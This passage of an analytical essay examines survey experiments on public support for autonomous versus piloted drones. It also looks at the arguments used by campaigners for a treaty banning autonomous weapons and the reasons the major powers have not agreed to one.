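| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times as high | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times as high | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times as high (could be chance) | about 66% |

The last three shares follow from the odds ratios the researchers report. When the machine was only as good as the pilot, nearly nine people in ten still wanted the pilot, so most people either placed some value on a human decision for its own sake or did not quite believe the figures. Most people chose the machine once it was even modestly better, but a third of the sample still wanted the pilot even when the piloted drone was much more dangerous to civilians.

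In a separate sample of 300 Americans, respondents guessed on average that an autonomous drone had a 55 per cent risk of picking the wrong target, against 37 per cent for a piloted one. Those who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

The researchers told one group that officers in the chain of command would have to answer for unlawful deaths, but its members were not detectably more willing to use the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In another sample, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable if an autonomous drone killed civilians, yet they were no less likely than the others to choose the drone. The public seems to accept the argument about an accountability gap, to which Human Rights Watch had devoted a report, without becoming less willing to use autonomous drones.

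The dignity argument did a little better. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants said how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignified treatment and that only people may take human life, and they judged a proposal to let an autonomous machine execute prisoners. Those whose answers showed more concern for dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but even they tended to put that concern aside when the piloted drone was more dangerous to civilians. When the researchers asked the 1,037 people to compare the two drones, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity, while 41 per cent thought that killing by computer program was less ethical.

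Many people, then, feel that something is wrong with a machine deciding to kill, but do not call it an offence to dignity. One participant wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands." This is the concern about delegating killing to machines, and campaigners may persuade more people by expressing it in such words than by using Kant's language of dignity.

The results show that people respond most to the argument about mistakes, which Rosert and Sauer wanted to move down the list. But as they warned, that argument could also turn the public against a ban if the machines improve. Rosendorf and his colleagues suggest using both arguments together.

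### From respondents to governments

The findings extend beyond Americans. The Prague group and Anja Dahlmann repeated the exercise in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more favourable to the weapons overall.

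None of these surveys tested the people who write treaties. Respondents chose between two drones for one strike in one village, and the choice didn't affect them, whereas a diplomat follows instructions from a government that is deciding whether to give up a weapon its rival may keep. Diplomats have probably heard every argument several times, so a new phrase will affect them less than it affects someone who first meets the subject in a questionnaire. Rosendorf and his colleagues warn that politicians and soldiers may think quite differently from the public. Experiments on other foreign policy questions have found that politicians adjust their views when they see poll results, but only if they already care about the issue, and autonomous weapons have decided few elections.

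Public sympathy may achieve little, as Germany shows. In a 2018 poll, 71 per cent of Germans opposed giving AI control over weapons in war. Since 2013, German governing parties have promised in their coalition agreements to work for a ban. Yet Rosert and Sauer found in 2020 that Austria was the only EU member calling for immediate negotiations on a binding instrument.

The experiments also leave out the fears of mass killing. Horowitz proposed testing moral and humanitarian arguments against the weapons alongside military ones in favour, but neither his study nor the Prague group's main experiment presented respondents with a swarm. It is still unknown whether an image like the one in *Slaughterbots* would keep people's opposition steady even if the drone were more accurate. A respondent who trusts a machine to hit the right house might be much less comfortable with ten thousand of them.

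### Consensus, military value and rivals

The consensus practice in Geneva, the usual explanation for the lack of a treaty, lets one important government block one by objecting. It does not explain why a government objects, and the same forum agreed to the laser ban under the same practice.

The military value of the weapons explains more. States that renounced blinding lasers gave up an effect they could do without and kept the rest of the technology. Renouncing autonomous weapons would leave states with remotely piloted drones, which depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no such link. Campaigners against mines could cite studies to support their claim that mines were not much use, but nobody could now make that case about autonomous drones to an army in eastern Europe.

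Relations between the major powers have also changed. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to avoid dangerous military activities, including the use of blinding lasers, six years before those lasers were banned. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, calls the present an "arms control winter", though he still considers rules on autonomous weapons feasible. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban. They had accepted the most successful humanitarian argument of the past half century, and some had destroyed their mines, but the threat from Russia outweighed it. All but Finland had also abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons.

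The argument over definitions has also slowed the talks. Windfeld (2025), in *Struggles over epistemic capital*, holds that it reflects both disagreement among states and rivalry among experts, who offer competing accounts of what the weapons can do. The argument probably delayed the talks more than it prevented a treaty, since the experts agreed on a characterisation in September 2026 and the major powers still refused to negotiate.

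The campaign has won neither a treaty that binds Russia, the United States and China nor one among willing states, and the choice of argument matters more for the second. Those three governments would need to see an advantage in a treaty, and no wording about dignity or civilians seems likely to supply one. A treaty among willing states needs a government to host it, enough members, and a stigma strong enough to affect countries that stay out. Rosert and Sauer report that the mine ban has nearly ended production and trade and has influenced even states that never joined. Such a stigma depends on how people describe the weapon, so a clearer and more durable argument might help there. The campaign's supporters have so far preferred to keep the major powers in the talks.

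### Would the major powers have listened to a security argument?

The major powers heard plenty of arguments about their own safety, which someone who fears arms races more than affronts to dignity may think the campaign should have made. Arms controllers had raised concerns about stability before Human Rights Watch took up the cause, in 2015 thousands of AI researchers warned of an arms race, and the General Assembly has listed escalation among the dangers since 2024. Before the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots' *Advocacy briefing* recommended negotiations as an answer to "escalating tensions" as well as to humanitarian risks.

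Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, accuse the campaign of "over-securitisation". Political scientists use "securitisation" to mean presenting a problem as a threat so grave that it calls for exceptional measures. Rosert and Sauer, by contrast, thought the campaign's message contained too much about the law of war. Since these critics recommend opposite changes to the message, the campaign may have failed for other reasons.

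Warnings of an arms race work poorly on the governments that would run it. A defence minister who hears that autonomous weapons are the third revolution in warfare, and that rivals are bound to build them, has a reason to build them quickly. Horowitz found something similar among ordinary people. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that respondents' moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the weapons.

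Security arguments have worked where a weapon endangered its owner or helped its owner's rivals. Before Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, scientists had been arguing that the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap means of mass killing that poorer states could copy. Stuart Russell makes a similar argument against swarms of small, cheap weapons, and it ought to worry a great power. But Nixon could give up biological weapons without losing a battle. Cheap drones are now deciding battles, and the weaker side in a war has the most reason to want them.

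The two most powerful governments did respond to a shared danger when Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because neither stood to gain from a launch by mistake. A security argument to the same governments might have persuaded them to keep autonomous swarms away from each other's nuclear forces, or to agree on a way of calling off an accidental clash. Those promises would have been valuable but limited. They would not have covered a gun at a checkpoint, a police robot or a government's use of drones against its own people, and most of the 130 countries that want a treaty would have had no part in making them.

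Campaigners have drawn a different lesson, which is to keep arguing from the harm that weapons do to people. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (May 2026), a guide based on the experience of campaigners against several kinds of weapon, sets out ways to adapt their messages, partnerships and tactics to harder times while preserving "fundamental principles". Arguing from harm will not bring in Russia or the United States soon, but the mine and cluster-bomb treaties went ahead without them on the same argument.
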